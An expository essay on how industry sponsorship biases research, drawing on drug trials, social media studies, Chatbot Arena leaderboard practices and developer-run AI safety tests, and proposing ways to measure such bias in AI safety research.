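*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 63 animal studies of statins and clogged arteries. The statins appeared to work less well in the studies with company money, where the average benefit was 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 1.99 in studies with only non-industry funding. Yet 18 of the 19 studies with company money (95%) reached conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 others (75%).

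Krauth and colleagues suggest that a company gains by being cautious about animal results, because an ineffective drug that looks good in rabbits will cost it a great deal in failed human trials. If this is right, the direction of sponsorship bias depends on what the sponsor needs at each stage of research, and critics who assume that companies always want bigger effects will sometimes look for the wrong bias. The explanation is speculative, though. Only three of the 63 studies were funded solely by industry, and the difference in conclusions was borderline statistically significant.

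The way researchers score papers can also produce a gap between results and conclusions. Of the 23 sweetener reviews without declared industry funding, one had favourable results and 15 had favourable conclusions. Mandrioli and colleagues scored mixed results as unfavourable, but scored a conclusion that the evidence was inconclusive as favourable, because such a conclusion supports the view that the drinks do no harm. A cautious review of mixed evidence could therefore score as unfavourable on results and favourable on conclusions without any spin.

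### Do companies just test better drugs?

Company trials could produce more favourable results for reasons other than bias. A company will want to spend its money on drugs that already look promising, whereas a university team might test a less promising one. Companies also tend to run different kinds of trials from academics, which could confound the comparison. Separating these explanations from bias requires comparing trials of the same drugs under different sponsors.

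Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials in which different companies and public bodies had tested the same antidepressants or antipsychotics against each other. For example, Wyeth was the only funder of 14 trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor was more effective in 12 of them. Effexor was more effective in only one of the three trials that had other funding.

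Oostrom estimates the effect of sponsorship by comparing the gap between two treatments in sponsored trials with the same gap in other trials. In trials sponsored by the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded to treatment, meaning that their depression score fell by at least half. On a placebo, 31% did, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker's involvement, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The estimated effect of sponsorship is therefore 14 points. Subtracting the placebo response matters because patients in the sponsored trials did better even on placebo, probably for reasons unrelated to paroxetine.

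She extended this to 509 published trials, using a regression that gave each drug its own baseline in each pairing so that only a change of sponsor within a pairing could affect the estimate. A drug's advantage over the other treatments in its trial was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was involved. The average advantage was 0.35, so sponsorship made a drug look 49% more effective. The effect was 83% when she used only differences among industry-funded trials, where rival companies could influence results in opposite directions, and 39% when she compared industry-funded trials with independent ones.

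Oostrom found that companies chose more effective drugs to test than governments and academics did, so the explanation that companies test better drugs is partly right. Companies also tested their drugs against weaker competitors, which is a more questionable way to get a good result. Both choices inflate the difference in a simple comparison of company and independent trials, but neither can explain the 49% difference she found, because she compared trials that tested the same drug against the same competitors.

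Timing might also explain some of the effect. Companies run many trials around a drug's approval, and a drug may win approval partly through lucky results that later trials don't repeat. When Oostrom kept only trials published after approval, the effect fell by 15% but remained statistically significant.

Differences in trial type did not explain much either. Adjusting for the trials' length and size, the dose, and the patients' age, sex and initial severity of illness reduced the estimate only from 0.17 to 0.16. By another calculation, the characteristics she could observe accounted for 4% of the effect, but the interval ran from −38% to 45%, so they could explain much more. She could not observe some other differences, such as how closely staff monitored patients.

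Selective publication, meaning publishing favourable results but not unfavourable ones, appears to contribute most to the sponsorship effect. When Oostrom added the 77 unpublished trials she had data on, the effect fell by 20%. But many trials were still missing, since her data included results for only 23% of 163 comparable antidepressant trials in a public registry. If each unpublished trial in her data represented four, the effect would fall by about half. If every trial in her data represented four, and the missing ones resembled the unpublished trials she had seen, it would fall by about 90%. Oostrom calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise, and the gap between 20% and 90% gives a fair idea of how uncertain it is. The effect was smaller after 2005, when leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, although other rules and norms on openness were changing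 too.

Her study comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of the sponsor's involvement. But it covers only two classes of psychiatric drugs, and the effect for antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant. Psychiatrists and psychologists rate patients' symptoms by observation, and a sponsor may have less room to affect a trial that counts deaths.

### Evidence that the effect is smaller

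Research in other areas of medicine has found that sponsorship has a weaker effect on the reported size of a treatment's benefit. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (2023), Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues combined eight studies that compared commercially funded trials with others in the same meta-analysis. The studies covered 2,725 trials in 264 meta-analyses. A meta-analysis pools trials of roughly the same treatment, so this design also removes much of the advantage companies get by picking better drugs.

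Nejstgaard and colleagues divided the odds ratio for the treatment in commercially funded trials by the odds ratio in other trials, so a figure below 1 meant that the commercial trials showed larger benefits. The overall figure was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, so they could not rule out that funding made no difference. But some of the eight studies classified trials only by whether a company paid, and others by whether the company was in a position to influence the trial. The figure was 1.06 for the first group and 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) for the second, which means that trials at high risk of company influence exaggerated benefits by about 12%. The researchers had planned this division in advance, but they still call for confirmation. Some confirmation may come from a larger database called COMFIT. A preliminary estimate from about a fifth of its meta-analyses, reported in an abstract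 for the Peer Review Congress, was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96).

These findings are compatible with Cochrane's. Cochrane measured how often studies were favourable, which often depends on statistical significance, and a large trial can reach significance with a benefit that a small trial would miss. In the study of the most-cited trials, industry alone funded 41% of the smallest third, 58% of the middle third and 52% of the largest. Companies could therefore report more successes partly because they can afford bigger trials.

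In their Cochrane review, Lundh and colleagues concluded that the bias in company-sponsored studies arises from something that standard quality checks don't measure, such as comparing a drug with a weak competitor. Carelessness is a poor explanation for the companies' favourable results, because the review found no difference in how well company and independent studies handled randomisation or dropouts. Company studies also more often had adequate blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. In the statin trials, adequate blinding went with fewer favourable results, so the companies' better blinding should have made their results less favourable.

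In some fields, reviewers have found no clear effect of sponsorship. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* (Mugambi, Musekiwa and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or with fibres that feed them, and found no significant association between the funder and most outcomes and conclusions. The exceptions were antibiotic use and conclusions about weight gain. But food companies had paid for 40 of the trials and only 11 had declared non-industry funding, so the review could have detected only a very large difference.

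*Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* reports that the main outcome was positive in 46.9% of industry-funded hand surgery trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.503), and the review contrasts it with earlier research that did find an effect. But the ratio of the two percentages is 1.26, almost exactly Cochrane's figure for results. The sample was too small to distinguish an effect of the usual size from no effect, so the null result is weak evidence that sponsorship made no difference.

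### The comparison that AI research lacks

The researchers who counted AI academics' company ties, papers and citations did not compare the conclusions of company-funded and independent papers, so their work gives no equivalent for AI safety research of Cochrane's risk ratio of 1.27.

The simplest way to get a similar estimate for AI research would be to sort safety papers by funder and count how many reached conclusions that suit the company. About 200 papers in each group would give a good chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 64%. However, this method would have the same weakness as the simpler drug comparisons, because company-funded and independent researchers may study different models and ask different questions.

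A stronger study would borrow Oostrom's design. Several teams could test how often two models, A and B, refuse dangerous requests. If A's refusal rate is ten percentage points higher than B's when A's developer pays for the test, and two points higher when neither developer does, the estimated sponsorship effect is eight points. Tests that B's developer pays for would be especially useful, since the drug studies found the largest differences between competitors' trials. Prozac was the same molecule in 1990 and 2005, but a developer can change a model within months and keep its name, so the teams would need to test the same versions.

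The people scoring the papers should not know who funded them. They would need to score results separately from conclusions, apply consistent rules to mixed or inconclusive findings, and decide beforehand what counts as favourable. Deciding that is easy for a drug but harder for AI research, because a frontier developer might sometimes welcome a paper that describes its models as dangerous. The scorers would also need to record grants, jobs and free access to models separately.

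Oostrom's estimate of the missing trials would be the hardest thing to reproduce in AI research. She could make it because a public registry listed trials that had started, including many whose results never appeared. Unless AI researchers can find a similar list of safety tests, they can compare only published work, and they could miss tests that a developer ran and decided not to publish.

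## How design and publication choices tilt the record without fraud

A sponsor can tilt a study without falsifying any data, because every study requires choices that honest researchers could make in more than one way. These include what to compare the product with, what dose to give, what to measure, how big a difference counts, how to analyse the results, whether to publish them and whose names go on the paper. A company that makes most of these decisions can favour itself slightly at each step. The Cochrane reviewers concluded that the bias comes from something standard quality checks don't measure, and most of these choices fit that description.

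### Planning a trial that the sponsor's drug can win

Companies that make antipsychotic drugs often test them against competitors' drugs. Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of such trials. In the abstracts of the 30 that a manufacturer had funded, they replaced the drugs' names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and hid the doses. Two doctors who did not know the sponsors judged that 27 of the 30 abstracts favoured the sponsor's drug. Peer review made no visible difference, since 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts also favoured the sponsor's drug.

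Some company-funded drug trials have contradicted one another. Eli Lilly funded five comparisons of its drug olanzapine with Janssen's risperidone, and all five favoured olanzapine, according to California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments*. Janssen funded four, and three favoured risperidone. The two drugs can't both be better in general, but each could be better under the conditions its maker chose.

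Heres and colleagues then read the full reports to see what those conditions were. One of the clearest problems was the dose of the rival drug. Studies in the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without treating the illness any better. Trials by risperidone's own manufacturer used as little as 2 to 6 mg. Competitors' trials consistently used more, and some allowed up to 12 mg. Trials that included olanzapine often capped it at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg. Either choice can make a rival drug compare badly, because too much of it makes patients feel worse and too little fails to help them.

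The choice of patients matters too. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when some of the newer drugs were tested against it, so some patients in those trials may already have tried it without success. Researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded such patients. A short trial can also favor one drug. Doctors have to raise the dose of risperidone in steps but can start olanzapine at full strength, which gives olanzapine an early advantage.

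Some trials aimed only to show that a new drug was not much worse than an old one. Researchers planning such a trial must specify beforehand how much worse is acceptable. In two of these trials, a new drug could pass as equivalent with just over 60% of the old drug's effect. If the old drug lowered patients' symptom scores by 20 points, the new one could pass even if the data were consistent with a drop of only 12 or 13.

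Researchers and companies also made choices after the data were in. Patients often drop out of psychiatric trials, and researchers can either carry forward each dropout's last score or analyse only the patients they still have data for. In one trial the carried-forward scores showed no significant difference between the drugs, but the report presented the other analysis in detail. Some reports on olanzapine lacked information about sedation and weight gain, which are common side effects of the drug. Companies also presented the same trial on several conference posters with a different first author on each, so a doctor could mistake one trial for several independent ones.

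Heres and colleagues call most of these problems subtle and say they have no proof that any of them changed a result. Proving that would require repeating the trial without the questionable choice. They also think company trials are often better conducted than independent ones. The nine trials without company funding in their collection had groups as small as nine patients, and independent researchers can also choose a bad dose.

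The two doctors saw only abstracts, so their count also depends on how authors summed up their trials. Oostrom, who instead measured the drugs' effect on symptoms, found no statistically significant sponsorship effect for antipsychotics alone. Some of the 27 wins may therefore have come from how authors described modest differences.

### What the regulator saw and what doctors read

A company can design a fair trial and still mislead doctors by not publishing it or by changing the emphasis in the write-up. Outsiders usually can't see this, but US drug regulation produces a record they can check. A company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use to support an application, and state in advance how it will measure and analyse the outcome. It then submits the raw data, which the agency's statisticians use to check the analysis.

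*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) traced 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, from these files to the medical journals.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
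| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) were presented as positive. The FDA reviewed all 74 trials, including the unpublished ones, and judged only 38 (51%) to be positive.

In the 11 trials that journals published as positive contrary to the FDA's judgement, the planned main outcome was not statistically significant. Each paper highlighted a more favourable result instead. Nine left out the planned outcome, and two reported it less prominently.

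The drugs' average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the journals made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were. For the published trials alone, the FDA's data gave an average of 0.37. The missing trials therefore account for roughly 0.06 of the gap, and the way authors reported the published trials accounts for the remaining 0.04.

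All 12 drugs still did better than placebo when Turner's team counted the unpublished trials, Psychiatric News reported. The team could not tell whether companies had withheld failed trials or journals had rejected them. If journals prefer positive results, a university's failed trial could go unpublished too. But journals' preferences are less likely to explain why nine papers omitted their planned outcome, because authors normally decide what to put in a manuscript.

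Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Companies had run 30 trials of them, and the FDA judged half to be positive. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) appeared as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the 2022 paper's count. The exaggeration in the journals fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. They think that rules requiring companies to register trials publicly played a major part, though lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants may have led to much of the improvement anyway.

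Of the other eight negative trials, six never appeared in a journal. The remaining two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a paper that pooled them. Neither had shown a significant benefit by the planned method, but the pooled paper used a different method to account for patients who dropped out, which made the combined result significant. When the update's researchers pooled the two trials by the planned method, the benefit was 0.10 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.28, so the drug might have had no effect in those trials. The pooled paper did report the individual failures, but not until the fifth page of its results.

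This method compares each trial with its plan, so it detects switched outcomes and unpublished trials. It misses bias in the plan itself, such as too high a dose for a rival drug.

### Social media companies' studies of their own platforms

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that technology companies make similar choices when they study their own products. Most of the paper's cases come from social media, where companies have run large experiments for longer than AI developers have.

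One example of a favourable endpoint comes from Twitter, now X. Its researchers tested whether user-written notes could slow the spread of misleading posts, and found that people engaged less with a post after it got a note. But sharing naturally declines over time, and most of it had happened before the note appeared. If the researchers had measured all sharing of each post, before and after the note, the tool would have looked much less useful. The endpoint they chose is still a reasonable way to test whether people who see a note behave differently.

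Studies by Meta, which owns Facebook, have used different statistical thresholds for the platform's benefits and its possible harms. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the product had no effect, and researchers by convention treat values below 0.05 as significant. In a 2010 paper on Facebook use and well-being, Meta's researchers accepted values below 0.1 as evidence of benefits. Studies of Facebook's possible harms around the 2020 US election, which Meta ran with academics, were much stricter. In one of them, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow, Mason and colleagues, 2024), people deactivated their accounts. Deactivating Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the many outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.076, so the researchers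 did not count the effect as significant, although both values were below the 2010 paper's threshold.

The correction was good practice. If a product does nothing, testing 20 outcomes will produce, on average, about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. The researchers had registered their threshold before the analysis, and they reported in the paper's summary that Facebook may have affected the vote. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, another study from the same project, also applied a preregistered correction. The 2010 paper is 14 years older and had different lead authors, so the contrast is poor evidence that Meta planned a double standard.

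Even so, readers may get a distorted picture if studies of benefits are held to a lower standard of evidence than studies of harm. The effect that missed the threshold was not trivial. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the study's authors, told Nieman Lab that it was about one percentage point of Trump's vote share. An estimate of that size with a corrected value of 0.076 is weak evidence that Facebook affected the vote, and it does not support the conclusion that Facebook had no effect.

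According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures on Facebook while the 2020 research was under way, which reduced the amount of harmful content. The published work did not disclose these measures, so its reviewers and editors could not take them into account. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters to factory chimneys only while someone is measuring the pollution.

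Platform-wide measures would have affected users in every arm of an experiment, so the comparison between the arms could still be fair. But the experiment would be comparing some alternative with a Facebook that had unusually little harmful content, where a harmful feature might do less damage than in an ordinary month. Meta may have had good reasons to act against harmful content during a tense election, whatever the effect on the research, though the failure to disclose the measures is harder to excuse.

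Some designs are likely to underestimate harm even if nobody interferes. Most people already use social media, so researchers usually ask them to stop for a few weeks and see what changes. Depression or extremism that built up over years may not go away in that time. People who stop still live among people who haven't, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues liken to being a non-smoker in an office full of smokers.

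Companies also decide which of their own findings to publish. Meta has published research indicating that Facebook helps people grieve, live longer and vote. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that each finding may be true. They also discuss a paper by Facebook employees reporting that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts. Hate speech was also falling on other platforms at the time, after a peak during the 2020 protests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper in which Facebook reported a failed measure against hate speech, and they suspect that the company had tried other measures. Without something like the FDA's files on drug trials, they can't find out.

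A company may sometimes prevent evidence from existing at all. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in its virtual reality products. They said that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using the headsets. Meta responded that any deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors. A register of studies would not have helped here, because it would not include studies that lawyers had persuaded researchers not to conduct.

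Google's instruction to its researchers to "strike a positive tone" is a milder intervention. A researcher can follow it without changing any numbers, and the paper's conclusions will then be rosier than its results, as in some company drug trials. Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 followed a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots. Google denied firing her and said she had resigned. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that she had refused to retract published work, but the paper came out only in March 2021, so the dispute was over whether it should appear with Google's name on it. Her case is well known because she made it public, but nobody outside Google can count the papers that its staff softened or dropped without complaint.

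### Publishing the best of 27 models

The best-documented case of selective publication about AI models themselves concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by how much people like them. A user types in a question, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a statistical model similar to those used in chess and other sports. A model that scores 20 points above another should win about 53% of the votes between them.

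*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that companies could enter many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under false names, see how each one scored, and publish only the best. In a sample of the site's contests from January to March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google on the main ranking. Meta had 43 counting a separate ranking for models that handle images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

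Picking the best of many versions inflates the score even if all of them are equally good. Each score depends partly on which users happened to vote, so the highest of many will usually be a lucky one. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of one model without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

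Singh and colleagues also entered two slightly different versions of another model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Choosing the better one is less obviously wrong. A drug company also tries several compounds and develops the most promising, which is acceptable as long as it then tests that one on new patients.

Arena, which runs the site, made much the same point in its reply. New votes keep coming in after a model's release, so the lucky part of its score fades. Arena put the initial boost at around 11 points for a company that tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes. This is less than the figure of 20 points mainly because more votes mean less noise. Arena also said that the scores of the identical copies differed by no more than chance would allow. That is true, and those chance differences are why a company gains by picking the highest-scoring copy. Arena denied favouritism,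 saying that every company may test as many versions as the site has room for and that its rules had been public since March 2024. It promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten versions at once.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers, including the lead authors, work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena was defending its own product. But they agree on the main facts. Companies tested several versions in private, and the site published scores only for publicly available models, a rule that also appears in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. The losing versions' scores stayed private, like the unpublished antidepressant trials. Publishing only the best of many scores looks less serious here than selective publication was for antidepressants, because new votes correct a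 lucky score, while doctors had no such correction for a lucky trial.

A company can also train its models to appeal to the site's voters. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's contests. When they trained a model on a mixture that was 70% contest data, instead of one with none, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that the test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it does not show how real voters would respond. New votes would not remove such an advantage, because voters would keep preferring the same style of answer.

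### Safety tests that the developer runs

Frontier developers also choose and run many of the safety tests they report when they release a model, usually in a document called a system card. They face most of the same choices as a drug company. They decide whether to compare the new model with a competitor's or with their own previous one. They also choose which outcome to measure, such as whether the model refuses a blunt request for help with a weapon, or whether a persistent user can persuade it to help over a long conversation. Finally, they decide what score counts as dangerous and which tests to report.

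The closest equivalent of the dose is how much effort testers put into making the model fail. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in every hundred attempts, a tester who asks once will almost certainly record a refusal, while one who asks a hundred times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. Both could truthfully report that they had tested the model with a dangerous request, but the first result would look much better. A single attempt can be a defensible choice, as a low dose of a rival drug can, for instance if most users would ask only once.

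Drug companies make these choices under closer supervision than AI developers, which have no regulator that examines their safety tests as the FDA examines drug trials. Without files like the FDA's, nobody can check system cards against a fuller record, as Turner's team did with published antidepressant trials.

Outsiders can, however, repeat many of the tests on a released model. Repeating a drug trial means recruiting patients, about 440 in a typical trial of the newer antidepressants, and treating them for weeks or months. Repeating a test of whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests may take one researcher a few days and a modest computing bill. A developer that exaggerated its model's refusal rate would risk being caught by outside researchers or by competitors, who have good reason to check. Singh and colleagues gathered much of their evidence this way, by watching the site's contests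 and entering their own models.

This protection is weaker for tests that use secret questions or a version of the model without its usual safeguards, since outsiders often can't get either. It is also weaker for models that the developer has since replaced. It hardly exists for experiments like those on Facebook's feeds, because only Meta can change what millions of its users see.

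## How sponsors shift a field by choosing whom to fund

A sponsor can shift a field without interfering in any study. Researchers who work on the same question often prefer different methods, and some methods give results that suit a company better. If the company funds the researchers who already use those methods, they can run more studies, publish more papers and train more students in the same methods. After some years most of the field's evidence may favour the company, even though no researcher has changed her mind or distorted a result. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, call this process industrial selection.

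Holman and Bruner argue that industrial selection, in which a sponsor shifts a field by choosing whom to fund, needs three conditions. Researchers must disagree about methods, the field must give more influence to those who produce the most, and the sponsor must be free to choose whom it pays. Company-funded scientists often reply to critics that the money has not affected their work. Under industrial selection they are right, but the sponsor's choice of whom to fund can still bias the field.

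### Heart drugs that suppressed the symptom

In 1979 Bernard Lown, a Harvard cardiologist, proposed that drugs might prevent heart attacks by suppressing irregular heartbeats. But he warned that the available drugs could make an irregular heartbeat worse, and he thought the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged them by whether patients died.

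Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, were more enthusiastic. They judged a drug by whether it reduced the number of irregular beats. That number is a surrogate endpoint, an easily measured substitute for the outcome patients care about. A trial could show an effect on heart rhythm within days or weeks, whereas a trial that counted deaths would take years and cost far more.

According to Holman and Bruner, drug companies sought out researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. The manufacturers convened a conference on how the FDA should evaluate these drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker called measuring deaths "unreasonably expensive". Researchers who disagreed attended but gave none of the talks on how to measure whether the drugs worked. Companies went on paying for studies of heart rhythm in the early 1980s, and researchers without company money adopted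 the method too. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers whose views stayed favourable kept their funding, published prolifically, and went on to write textbooks and sit on FDA advisory panels. Morganroth recommended much the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with the companies.

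The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, compared deaths among heart attack survivors who took the drugs with deaths among those who took a placebo. It included only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, which was the effect the earlier studies had measured. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) on two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on the placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). Doctors had prescribed the drugs widely, and Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands. Many company-funded researchers played leading parts in CAST, which suggests that they had honestly believed in the drugs.

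The companies did more than choose researchers, however. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) draws on a separate, fuller account by Holman, in which Morganroth repeatedly used his position as chair to prevent critical discussion of the rhythm measure. The companies published the same study several times in different journals, sometimes hindered the publication of contrary evidence, and hired friendly researchers to teach seminars for doctors. Selection explains how Morganroth came to chair the conference, but some of the later bias came from active steering, and how much is unclear from the history.

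The FDA accepted the rhythm measure, although several of its staff acknowledged that it did not guarantee a benefit to patients. Regulators can make industrial selection harder by insisting on one method, which leaves companies fewer alternatives. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, argues that rules on bringing drugs to market limit industry's influence in this way. With the heart drugs, though, the FDA settled on the method that favoured the companies. No regulator prescribes a method for AI safety research, so a company that wanted to select among researchers would have a wide variety of methods to choose from.

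### A simulated field that money cannot corrupt

The money may have influenced the heart researchers without their noticing, so Holman and Bruner simulated a field in which this is impossible. Twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. Patients recover 45% of the time with the drug and 50% without it, so the drug does harm, but the researchers don't know that. In each round, every researcher tries the option she thinks is better on 50 to 100 patients, shares her results, and revises her beliefs.

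Each researcher also has her own way of deciding what counts as a recovery, so one may record a 49% success rate for the drug where another records 42%. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field. Newcomers are more likely to copy researchers who run more trials, just as students are more likely to train in large laboratories.

A company then gives money to every researcher whose method overstates the drug's benefit by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. The money pays for extra trials and does not change their beliefs or methods. Suppose four of the 20 researchers qualify and everyone runs 75 trials a round. Before the grants, the four run 20% of the trials. If each grant pays for 100 more, they run 700 of 1,900, or 37%. Their share of the evidence has nearly doubled, and so has the chance that the next newcomer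 will learn their method.

In the simulations, company funding made the field less likely to conclude that giving no treatment was better than giving the drug, and larger grants had a stronger effect. When all the researchers used the same method, funding had no effect because the company could not select among methods. Variety in methods misled the field even without a company, because some researchers happened to use methods that favoured the drug, and company funding made this problem worse.

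A public funder can add to the problem. In a simulation, a government agency that gave grants to the most productive researchers disproportionately funded those whom the company had already made productive, and the field became less accurate. The agency helped when it ignored company-funded trials in judging applicants. In the real case, many company-funded heart researchers also held government grants.

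The simulated researchers take each other's results at face value. They never ask why their colleagues' success rates differ, and none of them runs a trial like CAST to check a surrogate against deaths. Real scientists sometimes do, but it took about a decade with these drugs. The assumption that company money raises output has some support. Aitken and colleagues cite a 2005 study that found academics with industry funding publish more, though companies may also prefer to fund people who already publish a lot.

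### How honest studies can mislead outsiders

Besides changing which studies exist through industrial selection, a sponsor can choose which existing studies the public hears about. In 1954 the tobacco companies' research committee sent a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models how much such selective promotion could achieve by itself.

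Scientists in the model choose between two options. Option A is known to succeed half the time. Option B succeeds slightly more often, but the scientists know only that its success rate is a small fixed margin above or below A's. Each starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. Those who favour B test it on a number of subjects, while those who favour A use A and produce no new evidence about B. They share their results with some or all of their colleagues and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The simulation ends when everyone favours A or everyone is more than 99% sure that B is better.

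Policy makers do no research. They begin sceptical of B, with an average belief of 25%, and update their beliefs by the same rule, using the results of the scientists they listen to. A propagandist who wants them to prefer A can see every scientist's results but passes on only the studies in which B succeeded less than half the time. He has no contact with the scientists, and every study he passes on is real.

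He depends on bad luck in other people's experiments, and small experiments have more of it. If B's true success rate is 55%, a study with ten subjects will record fewer than five successes about 26% of the time. A study with 100 subjects will record fewer than 50 about 13% of the time. The difference is much larger when the total number of subjects is the same:

| How scientists divide 1,000 subjects | Chance that a study falls below half | Expected number of such studies |
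|---|---|---|
| 100 studies of 10 | 26% | 26 |
| 10 studies of 100 | 13% | 1.3 |
| 1 study of 1,000 | less than 0.1% | almost none |

The policy maker updates their belief by Bayes' rule. When B's true success rate must be either 55% or 45%, each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same factor, so only the difference between the number of successes and failures matters. For example, four successes in ten trials means two more failures than successes, which lowers a 25% belief that B is better to about 18%.

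Suppose that scientists run 100 studies of ten subjects each and record, on average, 550 successes and 450 failures. The 26 unfavourable studies contain 79 more failures than successes in total. A policy maker who reads all 100 studies, and then hears about those 26 again from the propagandist, still counts 21 more successes than failures and will come to believe the truth. A second policy maker, who reads only half of the studies, counts 50 more successes than failures, but the propagandist's 79 extra failures outweigh them. Her belief in B falls from 25% to about 0.1%. If the scientists had run ten studies of 100 subjects each, the propagandist would have had only about eight extra failures to pass on, and the second policy maker would have ended up nearly certain of the truth.

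Weatherall and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, many of which ended with all the scientists reaching the truth and the policy makers nearly certain of the falsehood. Policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists and when B's advantage was larger. Adding scientists often made things worse if policy makers still listened to the same number, because the newcomers produced more unlucky studies for the propagandist to use. When the researchers stopped policy makers from counting a study twice, the propagandist had less effect, but the pattern was similar.

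In another version, the propagandist pays for his own studies of B, conducts them properly, and publishes only the unfavourable ones. He does best by making each study as small as possible. With 1,000 subjects and one subject per study, he could publish about 450 failures and no successes. No journal would print a study of one patient, but smaller studies still favour him at realistic sizes. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that passing on other people's studies is often the better strategy, because it costs less and carries less risk of exposure. Industrial selection would help this strategy by increasing the number of favourable studies to pass on.

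The policy makers in the model are unusually trusting. They never ask why one source brings only bad news about B or look up the rest of the literature. A reviewer who pooled all the published studies would not be misled by the propagandist who only passes on selected studies, but could be misled by the one who hides his own unfavorable results. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't prove that the tobacco companies' campaign worked this way.

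Chatbot tests are cheap to repeat, so AI researchers can often use samples large enough to leave a propagandist few results that are misleading by chance. But if a biased method makes a model look safer than it is, more trials will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

### Which social media researchers the companies fund

The best data on whom technology companies support concern social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and several related journals. They searched public records for each author's links to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft (which owns LinkedIn), and checked every funding and employment link by hand.

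They counted a paper if any of its authors had a disclosable tie, meaning the author had been funded by, worked for or collaborated with a company recently enough that a journal's rules require declaring it. The period is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

| Group | Number examined | Share with a disclosable tie |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 295 | 49% |
| Authors | 1,210 | 21% |
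| Academics who edited the papers | 80 | 34% |
| Reviewers who agreed to be named | 82 | 30% |

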